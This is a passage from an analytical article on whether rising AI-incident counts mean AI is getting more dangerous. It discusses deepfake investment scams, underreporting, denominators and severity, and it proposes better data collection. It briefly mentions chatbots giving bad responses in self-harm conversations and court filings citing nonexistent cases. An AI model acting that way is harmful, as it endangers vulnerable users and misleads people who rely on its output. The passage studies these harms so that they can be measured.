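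Counts of deepfake investment scams have a similar problem. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's report for the previous year had no comparable section. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a public agency or consumer body.

The result then depends on the denominator. Almost all American adults use the internet, and that number has barely changed, so the harm per person who could be reached has probably risen. Harm per attempted scam may have risen or fallen, depending on how fast attempts grew. If the number of victims grew by half while attempts doubled, the rate per attempt fell by a quarter, but if attempts grew by only a fifth, it rose by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts probably grew faster than victims, but they rightly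 decline to classify the case on a guess.

Even a good count of attempts would not show whether AI had made people less safe. When people choose to use a chatbot, more use is mostly a sign that they find it helpful. With scams, however, cheap AI tools may be the reason there are more attempts. If a fraudster sends ten times as many fake videos and each is half as likely to succeed, there are five times as many victims. For deliberate harm, the number of victims per head of population is therefore a better measure of risk than the success rate per attempt.

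### How people read the rise

In an early article about its monitor, the OECD treated rising reports as a warning. It described incidents in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg" and argued that failing to deal with the risks could push democracies to breaking point. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Booth that AI "is already causing real world harm" and that news reports capture only a fraction of it.

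Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the higher counts mainly to AI's wider use, since small errors surface quickly in systems that deal with many customers. Atherton acknowledged to Booth that the increase also partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. If a technology's use triples and its harm rate falls by 45%, as in the chatbot estimate, people who worry about the number of victims and people who say the technology is getting safer can both be right. Underreporting is good evidence that the true level of harm is higher than the count, but it doesn't affect the trend if the databases miss the same share of incidents every year.

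The pattern across types of harm is some evidence that increased attention to AI does not fully explain the rise. According to Booth, the total number of records grew by more than half in 2025, and those about people's interactions with chatbots increased, while records of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell. A general surge of interest in AI should have raised all three categories. But journalists may have moved from one subject to another, and the records were sorted by a language-model tool that its developers had not fully validated.

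A count also doesn't reflect how severe the incidents are. Of the 148 records the AIID added between May and July 2026, 19 concerned failures in formal records, such as court filings that cited nonexistent cases, and 11 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers. A year with twice as many false citations and half as many deaths could have a higher total but be much less harmful.

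The counts are therefore reasonable evidence that AI harms more people than it did in 2022, since use has grown enormously and the harm rate would have had to fall just as fast to offset that growth. But they are poor evidence that a typical use of AI has become more dangerous, and in the two cases with enough data to classify, it had probably become less dangerous.

### The data that would decide it

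For chatbots, the most useful step would be for each large developer to grade a random sample of real conversations about self-harm every quarter, using the same test, and publish the results along with the total number of such conversations. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to measure a bad-response rate of 8% to within about two percentage points. Separate results for teenagers and for very long conversations would show whether bad responses were more common in those groups than the overall rate suggests.

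Scams require a different data source. Researchers could regularly survey randomly chosen adults about whether they had encountered a deepfake scam and whether they had lost money to one. This would measure both exposure and harm without relying on victims to complain, although people cannot always tell that a video is fake.

Researchers could estimate the chance that an incident is recorded by comparing a database with a more complete list, such as the robotaxi crashes reported to the regulator. Suppose the AIID held 10 of the 537 crashes reported in 2024 and 38 of the 1,021 reported in 2025. Its count would have nearly quadrupled, but reported crashes only nearly doubled. The AIID's coverage would also have doubled, from 1.9% to 3.7%, so better recording would account for about half of the proportional increase in its count.

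The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to collect data on how their models perform after release. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice specifies how to analyse this data. The AI Office could make the figures more useful by asking every developer for the same two numbers, exposure and harm, over the same period.
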